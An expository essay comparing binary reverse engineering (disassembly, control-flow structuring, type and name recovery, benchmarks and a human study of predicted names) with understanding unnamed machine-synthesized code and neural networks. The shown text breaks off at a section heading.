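# Binary reverse engineering as a model for understanding unnamed machine-generated code

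## Compiled programs, synthesized programs and what each leaves out

Binary reverse engineering is the work of finding out what a compiled program does, and how its parts fit together, without its source code. Security analysts do it to malicious software, and maintainers do it to old programs whose source code is lost. Computers now also produce code that comes with little explanation. A program found by automated search may have functions labeled only by number, no comments, and no designer to ask. Experience with binaries is an obvious source of help in reading such programs, but the two kinds of code lack different things, and how far it helps depends on those differences.

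### From source code to a stripped binary

Programmers write source code in a language such as C. They name every variable, function, type and field, and these names are called identifiers. They also add comments, which have no effect when the program runs. A processor cannot run source code, so a compiler translates it into machine code, which consists of numeric instructions that move values between memory and the processor, do arithmetic on them, and jump from one place in the program to another. A program in this form is called a binary. Machine instructions refer to memory by address, so the compiler can leave out most of what helped a human reader. *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) lists variable names, types and comments among the information lost in compilation.

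A compiler can attach debugging information, a record of names and types that programmers use to trace faults. Software makers often remove it before release, and malware writers have good reason to do the same. A stripped binary has no function names, variable names or debugging information. Researchers who start from source code can produce a program's binary both stripped and with debugging information. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBENCH*, built both sets of binaries from the same programs to test how well language models recover names and types. The models work from the stripped set, and the debugging information in the other set supplies the correct answers. The original source code is the ground truth in such a test, because anyone can score a reconstruction against it.

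A decompiler turns machine code back into code resembling a high-level language. The two that researchers use most are Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency publishes, and the commercial Hex-Rays. Both produce C-like pseudocode, much of which will not compile. Decompiler research is more than thirty years old and, according to *Decaf* (2026), has shown that program analysis can at least partly recover many of the lost abstractions. Where the analysis fails, the output contains visible placeholders. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, give the examples of uVar1 for a variable without a name and undefined4 for a four-byte value of unknown type. In Hex-Rays output, according to *STRIDE* (2024), v1 and v2 are variables, a3 is an argument, and a variable that the function returns may be named "result".

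Decompiling is one part of reverse engineering, a term that comes from the military and industrial study of captured equipment in the mid-twentieth century. *SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines reverse engineering as extracting knowledge from an artifact to deduce its design, function and operation, and credits a 1990 paper by Chikofsky and Cross with the standard definition for software. An analyst may work on raw bytes, assembly code (a readable line for each machine instruction) or pseudocode. At the highest level, according to *SoK*, the analyst infers the program's specification and what its authors intended.

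### Programs that come from search

In program synthesis a person supplies a specification, a set of examples or a score, and a computer looks for a program that satisfies it. The result is a synthesized program. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, give the usual formal version. A task *t* is a list of input-output pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and a solution is any program π for which π(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ on every pair. A great many programs qualify, among them a bare lookup table that repeats the given answers and is useless on anything else. To choose between them, the search maximizes

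log *p*(*t* | π) + log *p*(π | *L*)

where *L* is the library of functions the program may use. The first term is zero if the program fits every example and minus infinity if it does not. The second falls as the program gets longer, so among the programs that fit, short ones win.

DreamCoder, a system introduced by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), grows its library by alternating between solving tasks and reviewing its own solutions. It looks for recurring fragments, rewriting the solutions where necessary to expose them, and turns a fragment into a new function, called a learned library function, if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Given tasks on lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used the filter to find the maximum, then used the maximum to find the *n*th largest element, and finally sorted lists by taking the *n*th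 largest for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program needs five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. Written using only the starting primitives, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues call it "long and cryptic". They estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it in that form.

The library therefore holds much of what makes such a program readable, but it doesn't include names. People add names like "filter" and "maximum" to DreamCoder's functions afterward. Stitch, the compression tool inside LILO, numbers the functions it extracts, as in fn_42 and fn_43.

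### One function in three forms

An invented function shows the difference. In C, a programmer might write:

```c
/* Count the days on which the river stood above flood level. */
int count_flood_days(const int *level_cm, int days, int flood_cm)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int day = 0; day < days; day++)
        if (level_cm[day] > flood_cm)
            count++;
    return count;
}
```

After compilation and stripping, a decompiler would return something close to this:

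```c
int sub_401136(__int64 a1, int a2, int a3)
{
  int i;
  int v5;

  v5 = 0;
  for ( i = 0; i < a2; ++i )
  {
    if ( *(int *)(a1 + 4LL * i) > a3 )
      ++v5;
  }
  return v5;
}
```

A synthesis system that had met the same need in several of its tasks might hold it as a library entry:

```
f17 = (λ (λ (length (filter (λ (> $0 $2)) $0))))
```

Each λ opens a function of one argument. $0 stands for the argument of the nearest enclosing λ, $1 for the argument of the next one out, and $2 for the one beyond that. So f17 takes a number and then a list, keeps the elements greater than the number, and counts them.

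The pseudocode has lost structure as well as names. The array of river levels has become a bare address, a1, to which the code adds four bytes at each step of the loop, and a reader has to work out that this means an array of integers. Decompilation can change the code more than this. *FidelityGPT* (2025) shows a function whose decompiled form has a for loop in place of a while loop and pointer arithmetic in place of array accesses. In an example from Won and colleagues, the source has a record with three fields, and the decompiler returns three separate local variables (local_1c, local_18 and local_14) with nothing to show that they belonged together.

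Because f17 has not been compiled, every step that the search assembled can still be read, and only names and a purpose are missing.

That "only" needs qualifying, because the example is an easy one. It uses primitives that people named "filter" and "length", but in a library that has grown, f17 might call f9 and f4 instead. One of LILO's solutions, which replaces each vowel in a word with an "s", reads `(fn_43 $0 's' fn_42)`. A reader who looks up fn_42 can quickly understand it, since it is a choice between the letters a, e, i, o and u. The entry for fn_43 takes longer to understand. It splits a string into characters, swaps those that match a pattern, and joins the pieces up again.

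Language models also have trouble with unnamed functions. Grand and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, on string-editing tasks, and it solved 76% of the test tasks on average. When they added a learned library whose functions were numbered rather than named, the figure fell to 53%. They suspected that the numbers obfuscated the code. Adding names and short descriptions written by a second model raised the figure to 63%. In a graphics domain, the numbered library also hurt performance, but adding names did not help. Missing names were therefore probably part of the problem in string editing, though adding them recovered less than half of the drop.

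### Behavior, purpose and rationale

A reader can know exactly what f17 does and still have no idea what it is for. In 1993 Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, proposed a test of whether a person understands a program. The person must be able to explain its structure, its behavior, its effects on its surroundings and its relation to the application domain, and must do so in terms that differ in kind from the tokens of the code. Their example, which they used again the next year in *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, is a program that "reserves an airline seat". The code for this is

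`if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat) then reserve(seat, customer)`

and the two descriptions are not interchangeable. The first draws on a reader's knowledge of airlines, passengers and bookings. The second is something a machine can execute. Finding the human concepts in a program and matching them to the code that realizes them is what Biggerstaff and colleagues call the concept assignment problem.

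Their line of code is easier than the problem it illustrates, since it contains the words "seat", "flight" and "reserve". Stripped, it might read

`if (v1 = f3(a1)) && f8(v1) then f12(v1, a2)`

which would do as well for a library loan or a missile launch.

Behavior is what code does on its inputs, purpose is what it is for in the world, and rationale is why someone built it this way and not another. Dramko and colleagues give the example of a function called real_time_2_tm. Its behavior is to subtract 1900 from one number and copy the result, with five other numbers, into a record. Its purpose is to convert a date and time into the form that other code expects. The rationale for subtracting 1900 is that the standard time record in C counts years from 1900, a convention defined outside the function. A reader who knows that convention will recognize the constant even in a stripped binary and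 guess the purpose from it, but the subtraction will seem arbitrary to anyone else.

A description can also cover a function's steps but omit their result. The model that named the functions in LILO's graphics library gave two polygon-drawing functions names about looping, moving and rotating. The names described the steps accurately but didn't mention that they draw a polygon.

Biggerstaff and colleagues thought that people recognize different kinds of concept from different evidence. Sorting, searching and numerical integration have recognizable patterns of steps, so a reader can identify a known algorithm (code that implements a published standard method) without any names. A reader needs other evidence to see that the arithmetic in a custom function, one specific to its program, means "reserve a seat". That evidence includes names, comments, the grouping of statements, conventions of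 the trade and prior knowledge of the domain. The researchers observed that people start on a large unfamiliar program by reading its data names, function names and comments, all of which stripping removes. Whether purpose can be recovered from code at all without them is still disputed.

The flood function had a purpose, and stripping removed the evidence of it. But a synthesizer that received only lists of numbers never had any information about rivers, and the f17 it produced may be used in one task about water levels and another about exam marks. If f17 has a rationale, it may be only that it made the library shorter.

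### Where people have used the comparison

The best-known use of the comparison concerns neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on large arrays of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compares the parameters to a compiled binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes from an input) to memory. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, then corresponds to reverse engineering.

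Olah argues that nobody can understand a function with many inputs by trying them all, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reverse engineers can still understand programs with enormous input spaces because the code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A neural network's parameters are a finite description too. But a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y stand for, and in a binary the reader must first divide memory into variables and then work out what each one means. Olah concludes that finding a network's meaningful variables is "arguably" the central task of interpretability, and that interpretability as a whole should be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

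Researchers still compare their work to reverse engineering, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does, and some now take the comparison literally. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, into programs in a simple symbolic language. Under a simplifying assumption about one component, the translation preserves the network's behavior exactly. The first version of the program is too long to be useful to a reader, because it grows exponentially with the number of layers. A second step searches for a smaller part of the program that suffices, and the result is often short and readable.

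The most complete recovery so far comes from an easier setting. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the parameters of a network directly, without training, so that it would play the video game Breakout. The models Opus 5.5 and Astra then turned one such network back into Python, and their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. They also succeeded when they knew nothing about the game, using about 46,000 and 21,000 output tokens respectively, and Opus 5.5 named the ball, its trail and the paddle. However, these networks contained an explicit plan. A trained network usually spreads its information across many units, and matching its output in every state would be much harder.

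All of this concerns neural networks, and applying it to synthesized code is a further step. Synthesized code is easier in one respect, because half of the job Olah describes, dividing memory into separate variables, is already done in f17, and only the meanings are missing. But symbolic form alone does not make code easy to understand. The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* disputes the common view that models built from logic or probability are easy to interpret while neural networks are not. It starts from a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which wets a sidewalk and makes it slippery. Replacing the five labels with X1 through X5 leaves every arrow in place, but nobody could then tell that the diagram is about a sidewalk.

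Size is a separate obstacle to understanding a program, even one with good names. In *Hunting Zombies*, Bau (2026) calls this "the interpretability problem without a neural network". Bau reviewed two entries in a contest in which coding agents translate the game NetHack, some 443,000 lines long, into JavaScript. Entries are scored on whether they draw the same screens as the original, so they are synthesized programs in the sense used here. In one recorded game, a pony bites a zombie and destroys it, and both entries draw the scene perfectly. One computes the damage, subtracts it from the zombie's hit points and determines that the zombie is dead. The other rolls the dice, discards the result and deletes a zombie that still has all its hit points. That code is ordinary JavaScript with readable names, but it is about 130,000 lines long, and Bau found the fault only by looking in the right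 place.

The great advantage of compiled programs as a model for all these cases is that researchers can check the answers. They can take a program whose source they have, compile and strip it, give it to a person or a machine to reverse engineer, and compare the result with the original. They can test whether the recovered code compiles and passes a fixed set of tests (re-executability), and whether it also behaves like the original on inputs outside those tests (behavioral agreement). They can also time the work. These measurements make the comparison with other unnamed code more precise, because they show how long recovery takes and how often it is wrong.

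## Rebuilding control flow and data layout from machine code

Conventional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays work in stages. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists these as disassembly, translation into an intermediate language, control-flow graph recovery, data-flow analysis, type inference, control-flow structuring and a final clean-up. Each stage works on the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake tends to spread.

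The function that counts flood days is short enough to follow through all of them. A compiler might turn it into eleven instructions:

```
        xor   eax, eax
        xor   ecx, ecx
top:    cmp   eax, esi
        jge   done
        cmp   dword ptr [rdi + rax*4], edx
        jle   next
        add   ecx, 1
next:   add   eax, 1
        jmp   top
done:   mov   eax, ecx
        ret
```

The registers eax, ecx, edx, esi and rdi are small storage locations inside the processor that instructions work on. The register eax is the lower half of the 64-bit register rax. Under the Linux calling convention, when the function starts, rdi holds the address of the river levels, esi holds the number of days and edx holds the flood level. The first two instructions set eax and ecx to zero. After that, eax counts the days and ecx counts the floods.

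### From bytes to a graph

The binary has no labels like "top" and "done", only bytes, and the disassembler has to decide which of them are instructions and which are data, though the two look the same. On Intel processors an instruction can be anything from one to fifteen bytes long, so a disassembler that starts one byte late reads different instructions. Data can be misread too. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a decompiler turned a two-character piece of text, a closing brace and a line break, into the number 2685, which the same two bytes can also represent. The program computes the destinations of indirect jumps while it runs, and if the disassembler cannot work out where such a jump may lead, it may miss the code there.

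The decompiler then translates, or "lifts", the instructions into an intermediate language that does not depend on the processor. Ghidra uses P-code and Hex-Rays uses microcode. Lifting makes side effects explicit. For example, Intel's push instruction becomes two operations, one that moves the stack pointer and one that stores a value. If the lifter describes an instruction incorrectly, every later stage analyzes a program that differs slightly from the original.

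The next step is to build the control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, runs of instructions with no jump into or out of the middle, and its edges show which block can follow which. The flood function has six blocks. One edge runs backward, from the jump at the end of the loop to the test at "top". Another skips the block that adds one to ecx.

Some edges are hard to get right because the compiler had information that the decompiler lacks. The C function exit ends the program and never returns, so the compiler GCC emits no code to run after a call to it. A decompiler without that information draws an edge from the call to whatever code comes next. Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, traced some of the tangled output of Hex-Rays to this cause.

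### Variables and types

A compiler can use one register for several variables. In the flood function, eax holds the day counter until the loop ends, and then `mov eax, ecx` overwrites it with the result. The decompiler uses data-flow analysis to find which write supplies the value for each read, and so splits eax into two variables. Conversely, a single variable in memory can appear at several offsets. Optimized code often locates variables relative to the stack pointer, which can move while the function runs, so the same variable may appear first at rsp+0x10 and later at rsp+0x18. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of type inference, notes that this can break a variable into fragments before type inference begins.

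An analyst infers types from how the program uses values. A value used as an address is a pointer, and one that floating-point instructions work on is probably a floating-point number. Most of the evidence in the flood function is in one instruction, `cmp dword ptr [rdi + rax*4], edx`. It reads memory at an address based on `rdi`, so `rdi` holds a pointer. It reads four bytes (a "dword") and multiplies the index by four, so the items are four bytes wide and lie end to end. The index starts at zero, goes up by one and stops at `esi`, which must therefore be the number of items. The jump that follows is `jle`, which is for signed numbers, whereas the compiler would have used `jbe` for unsigned ones. So the source code very probably used an array of signed four-byte integers, with its length in the second argument.

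The pseudocode in the previous section had most of this information in the awkward form `*(int *)(a1 + 4LL * i) > a3`. The pointer arithmetic appears only because the decompiler declared `a1` as a plain 64-bit number. If an analyst changes its type to `int *`, Hex-Rays can decompile the function again and print `a1[i]`.

Records (structs, in C) are harder to recover than arrays. A loop that moves through memory in equal steps suggests an array, but a record's field sits at a fixed offset, just as an ordinary variable does. Zheng and colleagues show a function that contains both a five-item array and a record for a point with fields x and y. Hex-Rays recovered the array but turned the record into two unrelated variables, v8 and v9. When the program reaches a record through a pointer, the decompiled code at least shows the fields as offsets from that pointer. In an example from Dramko and colleagues,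 the source line `encoder->end = buffer + size` came back as `*((_QWORD *)(a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2`. The whole function writes eight bytes at offsets 0, 8 and 16, and four bytes at offset 24. A reader can infer four fields from these writes, but any field that this function doesn't access will only show up in some other function.

Many inference systems treat all this as a set of constraints. For example, if the program copies A into B, then A's type must be compatible with B's. The system looks for the most specific types that satisfy every constraint. A variable that the program hardly uses produces too few constraints, and Zheng and colleagues report that it often ends up with a generic type.

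The best recent results come from running the code as well as reading it. In *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a layout for a record, and the system tests it by executing the function twice with inputs that differ in a single field. In one case, an eight-byte field could have been either a pointer or a large integer. The function reached its success branch when the field held a pointer, but when it held an integer, the function crashed as soon as it used the value as an address.

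On a benchmark of programs compiled with GCC, LOHRE recovered the correct layout 57.85% of the time on average, against 23.4% for the best earlier system in the comparison. Without the execution tests, its score fell to 19.28%. Heavy optimization lowered accuracy only from 60.6% to 56.1%, although the benchmark's makers had switched off inlining, one of the most disruptive optimizations. On Windows components, where the evidence about one record is often scattered over functions that never call each other, accuracy was only 35.6%. Each function took about 400 seconds and cost about three cents on average. Even with a language model and a way to test its guesses, LOHRE got the layout wrong about two times in five on the GCC benchmark, where conditions were fairly favorable.

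### Jumps into loops and conditionals

Control-flow structuring turns the graph into nested statements. Ghidra and Hex-Rays both use the usual method, pattern matching. The decompiler looks for a small group of blocks with a known shape, replaces the group with a single node, and repeats until one node is left. In the flood function, the edge that skips a block matches an if statement. Once that group is collapsed, the backward edge matches a loop.

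When no pattern fits, the decompiler removes an edge from the graph and instead writes a goto, an instruction to continue at another line. Yakdan (2015), in *Dream Decompiler*, counted 1,571 gotos in the 49,514 lines that Hex-Rays produced from a sample of the Zeus malware, or about one for every 32 lines.

Basque and colleagues compiled Coreutils, a standard set of Unix tools, with GCC's usual optimizations, decompiled it with Hex-Rays, and traced each of the 3,002 gotos in the output to its cause. Compiler transformations caused nearly all the spurious gotos, meaning those that weren't in the source code. Switching off seven optimizations one after another reduced the number of gotos to 602. Even unoptimized code is affected, because some transformations, which caused about 17% of the spurious gotos, stay on at every setting.

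One of these optimizations is jump threading. If a program tests a condition that an earlier test has already settled, GCC copies the code between the two tests so that one path can skip the second. In an example based on the Linux job scheduler, the source calls a function named refresh_jobs once, but the output of an older decompiler, Phoenix, has two calls to it and two gotos that are not in the source. Yakdan's decompiler, DREAM, avoids gotos entirely, but on the same example it printed the condition `a1 && (!a0 || EARLY_EXIT != a2)` where the programmer had tested a single variable.

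Basque and colleagues built SAILR, which looks for traces of particular GCC transformations and reverses them. They tested it on 7,355 functions whose source contains 1,367 gotos. Hex-Rays produced 6,115 gotos, SAILR 2,673 and DREAM none. Turning the recovered control-flow graph into that of the source took an average of 22.5 edits for Hex-Rays, 22.6 for SAILR and 46.0 for DREAM. By this measure, DREAM's goto-free code was the furthest from the source, and SAILR's was no closer than Hex-Rays's despite having far fewer gotos.

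Such trade-offs may be unavoidable. Behner, Enders and Padilla (2025) point out in *No Goto, No Cry?* that a decompiler can express any single-entry piece of code using only gotos, or using only extra variables that record where the program should go next. Copying code or conditions also works. Each makes the result harder to read in its own way, and they conclude that every method has to strike a balance.

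### Why the original cannot be recovered exactly

Different source programs can compile to the same binary. The flood function could have produced identical instructions if it had used a while loop instead of a for loop, or `*(level_cm + day)` instead of `level_cm[day]`. In the example from Zheng and colleagues, the programmer wrote one loop with array notation and another with a pointer, and Hex-Rays printed array notation for both. The unoptimized machine code still reflected this difference, because it stored the array's address in a separate variable before the second loop, but an optimizing compiler would usually remove that variable. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which covers 405 studies, defines the aim as rebuilding a higher-level program from whatever information is left, because the unique original generally cannot be recovered.

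Optimization makes machine code differ even more from its source. Inlining replaces a call with the body of the called function, so a step that had a name and a boundary becomes an unnamed part of the calling function. Some tools try to find inlined code and restore the call, but Abusabha and Hwang note that one of these tools becomes less accurate when the compiler has inlined several functions into the same region. Unrolling writes out the body of a loop several times. If the compiler completely unrolls a loop over five items, the graph has no backward edge left, and the result looks the same as five separate statements. A division by a constant often becomes a multiplication and a shift. The compiler may also set two neighboring fields to zero with one wide write, which makes them look like a single field.

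Named constants disappear even without optimization. One program in the study by Dramko and colleagues used the name CRYPT_ERRTYPE_ATTR_ABSENT for the value 3, and the decompiled code just has a 3.

The amount of information lost depends on the compiled format. Dramko and colleagues also decompiled 25 functions written in Java, whose compiled form keeps far more than machine code does. Apart from some unnecessary or missing type conversions, they found only a few errors, most of them subtle and probably due to bugs in the decompiler.

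### Visible placeholders and silent errors

Dramko and colleagues compared decompiled C functions with their source line by line and sorted the differences into 15 broad categories, with 52 labels in all. They excluded wrong names and types, which would have far outnumbered the other differences. They then asked what it would take to repair each kind of error. Given correct types, a mechanical rule could repair six of the categories, including pointer arithmetic in place of field access and records broken into separate variables. Rules of thumb help with others. For example, when a decompiled function writes a variable once and reads it once, the source had no such variable 85.9% of the time, so a tool can usually remove it. Missing names and constants have to be guessed from what other programs look like.

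They also ran the same 25 functions through four decompilers, adding the open-source RetDec and angr to Hex-Rays and Ghidra. The sample is small, but the tools clearly fail in different ways:

| Error | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | RetDec | angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer arithmetic in place of a record field | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Array access in place of a record field | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Return value added to a function that has none | 11 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
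| Return value missing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Expression that computes something different | 9 | 2 | 28 | 52 |

The errors in the first row are ugly but easy to see, and a conventional decompiler generally marks what it could not resolve. The name sub_401136 means that there is a function at that address and nothing else about it is certain, and dword_9368 means four bytes at address 9368. When angr prints a record with members padding_0 and field_8, it has found a field at offset 8 and no evidence about the eight bytes before it. A goto often marks a place where structuring failed. Dramko and colleagues quote a reverse engineer who said that Hex-Rays "is only wrong in specific ways".

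A placeholder is good evidence that something is missing, but code without placeholders is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because the errors in the last row of the table leave no mark. RetDec, for example, sometimes replaced a piece of text with the number 0. *Bin2Wrong* (2025) describes a tool that generates test programs to find cases where decompilers change what code does. The tool found 48 new bugs in seven decompilers, 30 of which have since been confirmed.

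Language models trained to decompile, covered in a later section, usually fill the gaps with something plausible. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a function that searches a hash table. Hex-Rays and Ghidra produce code full of bare offsets and numbered functions. A language model's version is much easier to read, but it incorrectly searches a tree instead of a hash table.

### What carries over to synthesized code

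A reader of the library function f17 can skip most of this work. There are no bytes to sort into code and data, no instructions to lift and no jumps to structure, and the variables are already separate. DreamCoder's language is also typed, so a program can infer from the primitives that f17 takes a number and a list of numbers and returns a number.

However, types of this kind don't show what a value means, and a constant such as 3 is as unexplained in a synthesized program as in a binary. Part of the difficulty of identifying a record's fields can also return. If a synthesized program keeps a width, a height and a color in one list, the reader has to notice that the first item is always used as a width, much as an analyst works out what the field at offset 8 is for.

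Some of the GCC optimizations that cause gotos merge identical code from different places, and SAILR undoes them by copying the code back. A system that learns a library similarly merges fragments because they have the same form, whether or not they do the same job. A reader can undo this by writing out a library function's body wherever it is used, although this makes the program longer.

Synthesized high-level code needs no disassembly, lifting or control-flow structuring, but the reader still has to work out names. The counts in the survey by Shimane and colleagues suggest that naming is a different kind of problem from the other three. Of the studies on disassembly, lifting and control-flow structuring, 132 of 152 use conventional analysis, while 31 of the 42 on name recovery use machine learning, because the binary no longer contains the names and a tool has to predict them from other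 programs.

The exception is synthesis that produces low-level code directly. Superoptimizers search for a short or fast sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. Anyone reading their output needs every stage from disassembly onward, and has fewer regular patterns to rely on. Pattern matching works on ordinary binaries because compilers build loops and conditionals from a limited stock of graph shapes, and Basque and colleagues could write SAILR because they could study what GCC does to those shapes. A search that doesn't start from loops and conditionals need not produce those shapes. A decompiler may still print a for loop for such code, but that loop is only a convenient description of the instructions, and there is no source code to compare it with.

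## Predicting missing names, and whether the names help readers

A stripped binary no longer contains most names, so a tool has to predict them from the names programmers have given to similar code.

A few names are easier to recover. Much of the conventional work that Shimane and colleagues classify as name recovery matches functions in a binary against signatures of known library code. Abusabha and Hwang describe how DREAM, the decompiler that avoids gotos, names some variables by rule. For example, the C function strcpy copies text from one place to another, so DREAM can name the two variables that a program passes to it after the source and the destination. Such methods need a link to something already known, and the function that counts flood days calls no other functions, so researchers train a model for code like this.

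### How a predictor learns names

To train a predictor, researchers compile open-source programs with and without debugging information. They decompile both versions and match the variables in one output to those in the other. For the flood function, this would pair a1 with level_cm, a2 with days, a3 with flood_cm and v5 with count. The model is given the stripped pseudocode and trained to predict the programmer's names. From many thousands of these examples, it learns which names usually go with which code, such as i for a variable that starts at zero and goes up by one in a loop.

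Matching the variables is hard because the decompiler may find different variables in the two binaries. For example, it may split a record into several variables in the stripped one. Won and colleagues therefore record which variable occupies each byte of a function's stack, the memory that holds its local variables. A four-byte integer at position 0 fills the entries for bytes 0 to 3. For each variable in the stripped version, a script looks up the byte at its position and finds the original name and type, even if the variable is only a fragment of a record.

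Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, trace the development of the main tools for predicting missing names. Jaffe and colleagues (2018) borrowed methods from machine translation, treating decompiled code as a garbled version of source code. DIRE (2019) added information about the code's structure, using one neural network to process the pseudocode as a sequence of words and another to process it as a graph. DIRECT (2021) used a transformer instead. DIRTY (2022) also used the layout of variables in memory, and predicted the names of types as well as variables. More recent tools, such as ReSym for variables and SymGen for functions, fine-tune large language models on decompiled code.

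### Current scores

Published scores for name prediction range from excellent to very poor. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) cites results in which VarBERT, a predictor from 2021, exactly matched up to 84.15% of the variable names in the source. Scores are far lower on REBench, a benchmark that Won and colleagues released in 2026.

REBench draws on 96 open-source projects, which its makers compiled for four types of processor at four levels of optimization. They trained seven open language models on 160,000 of the decompiled functions and tested them on 40,000 others. They scored the names by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted words that are right) with recall (the share of the original words that the model found). A perfect score is 1. These are the best results by any of the seven models:

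| Processor | Function names, no optimization | Function names, heaviest optimization | Variable names, no optimization | Variable names, heaviest optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 64-bit | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Intel, 32-bit | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ARM, 32-bit | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| MIPS, 32-bit | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Type names were harder still. The models had to match them exactly, and no score reached 0.06.

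All seven models have between 13 and 15 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025, so current models can do better than these figures. But the scores are much too low for the choice of model alone to explain. The same tool can also score very differently in different evaluations. AsmDepictor, which predicts function names from assembly code, had an F1 of 0.715 on its developers' own data and 0.05 in a later comparison.

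### Duplicates and other easy marks

Such gaps arise partly because programmers copy code. If copies of the same utility function appear in both the training set and the test set, a model can get the names right by reproducing what it memorized. The test then measures memorization, but an analyst with an unfamiliar binary needs predictions for code the model was not trained on.

Won and colleagues identified duplicate functions by comparing their assembly code and pseudocode rather than their names, because two functions with the same name may be quite different. They also dropped functions shorter than ten lines, many of which only pass a call on to an outside library. Together, these two filters cut the number of unoptimized 64-bit Intel functions from 4.64 million to 2.87 million (38%). Some duplicates probably remain, because optimization can make two copies of a function look different.

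It is hard to say how much of the difference between 84% and 0.21 comes from duplicates, because the tests also differ in other ways. For instance, VarBERT's pseudocode came from binaries that still had debugging information. Records stay in one piece in such code, which makes the variables easier to name.

Models that learn to predict names from one decompiler's output can do much worse on another's. In a further experiment, Won and colleagues decompiled 500 functions from the software of small ARM devices with both Ghidra and IDA Pro, which includes the Hex-Rays decompiler. The seven models had been trained only on Ghidra's output. For variable names, five of them scored between 0.16 and 0.20 on Ghidra's version of the functions but between 0.01 and 0.03 on IDA's. The machine code was identical, so the models must have relied heavily on the way Ghidra writes its pseudocode.

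Predicted function names in this device software scored below 0.09 with either decompiler. Won and colleagues suggest that such names are too specific to the devices. Their example is HAL_delay, which is common on this kind of hardware but does not appear in their training data.

### Why similarity to the original name is a weak measure

All these scores compare a predicted name with the programmer's own, which was only one of several reasonable choices. Won and colleagues cite a finding by Feitelson and colleagues that two developers naming the same function pick the same name only 6.9% of the time, so a test that required an exact match would fail most human experts.

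Measures that count matching letters have the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that "size" and "length" are as different as two words can be by these measures, although a programmer might use either for the same variable. REBench therefore splits names into words and gives credit for synonyms, but this can score misleading names too highly. In the benchmark's example, the original name is extract_trim_name and the prediction is get_file_name. The prediction would lead a reader to expect a function that looks up a file's name, yet it scores 0.8 because "name" matches and "get" counts as a synonym of "extract".

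Another approach is to turn names into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. Asjad tested this measure on pairs of names whose relation was already known. Accepted synonyms, such as "sum" and "total", scored 0.43 on average, and names from unrelated functions scored 0.31. Because good and irrelevant answers score so similarly, a small difference in average score is difficult to interpret.

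A deeper problem is that the measure scores a lucky guess about a function's purpose higher than a correct description of its behavior. Given the stripped version of the flood function, a good predictor might name the function count_greater and its arguments arr, n and threshold. These names describe the behavior accurately, but they would score badly against the original names, count_flood_days, level_cm, days and flood_cm. To score well, the model would have to guess that the numbers are river levels, and nothing in the stripped function supports that guess.

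### The experiment with DIRTY

A better test is whether the names help people. Yang and colleagues recruited 40 readers (30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person), all with some reverse engineering experience. Each reader saw four functions decompiled by Hex-Rays, none longer than 50 lines. One finds an item in an array by its key, another joins two file paths with exactly one separator between them, a third visits every node of a tree, and the fourth copies a block of data and can convert it to two's complement, a standard way of representing negative numbers. For each function, the researchers randomly gave each reader either the plain Hex-Rays version or one with DIRTY's names and types added.

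Readers answered two questions about each function, eight in all. They might have to say what value a variable would have at a certain line, what a few lines were for, or which argument did a certain job. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and how long it took. Their analysis accounted for the difficulty of each question and each reader's ability and experience.

DIRTY's labels did not significantly improve readers' accuracy. The odds of a correct answer were an estimated 7% lower with the labels (log-odds effect −0.074, standard error 0.227), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 40% lower to 45% higher. Readers with the labels took 26 seconds longer per question on average (standard error 17 seconds), which is not significant either. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

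Readers still preferred DIRTY's names to those of Hex-Rays. When asked how each argument's name had affected their understanding, they rated DIRTY's names about one point higher on a five-point scale, a highly significant difference. They did not rate DIRTY's types significantly higher.

The results differed greatly between functions, which the averages don't show. Readers with DIRTY's labels did better on the function that joins file paths, where the name str and a text type for the second argument probably helped. They also did better on the two's-complement function, although many complained that the types had hindered them. On one question about the array function, those who answered correctly took over three and a half minutes longer with the labels than without. DIRTY had given the name ret, the usual name for a return value, to a variable that the function never returns. It had also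 labeled a pointer to the array's contents as the array's size.

### Two swapped labels

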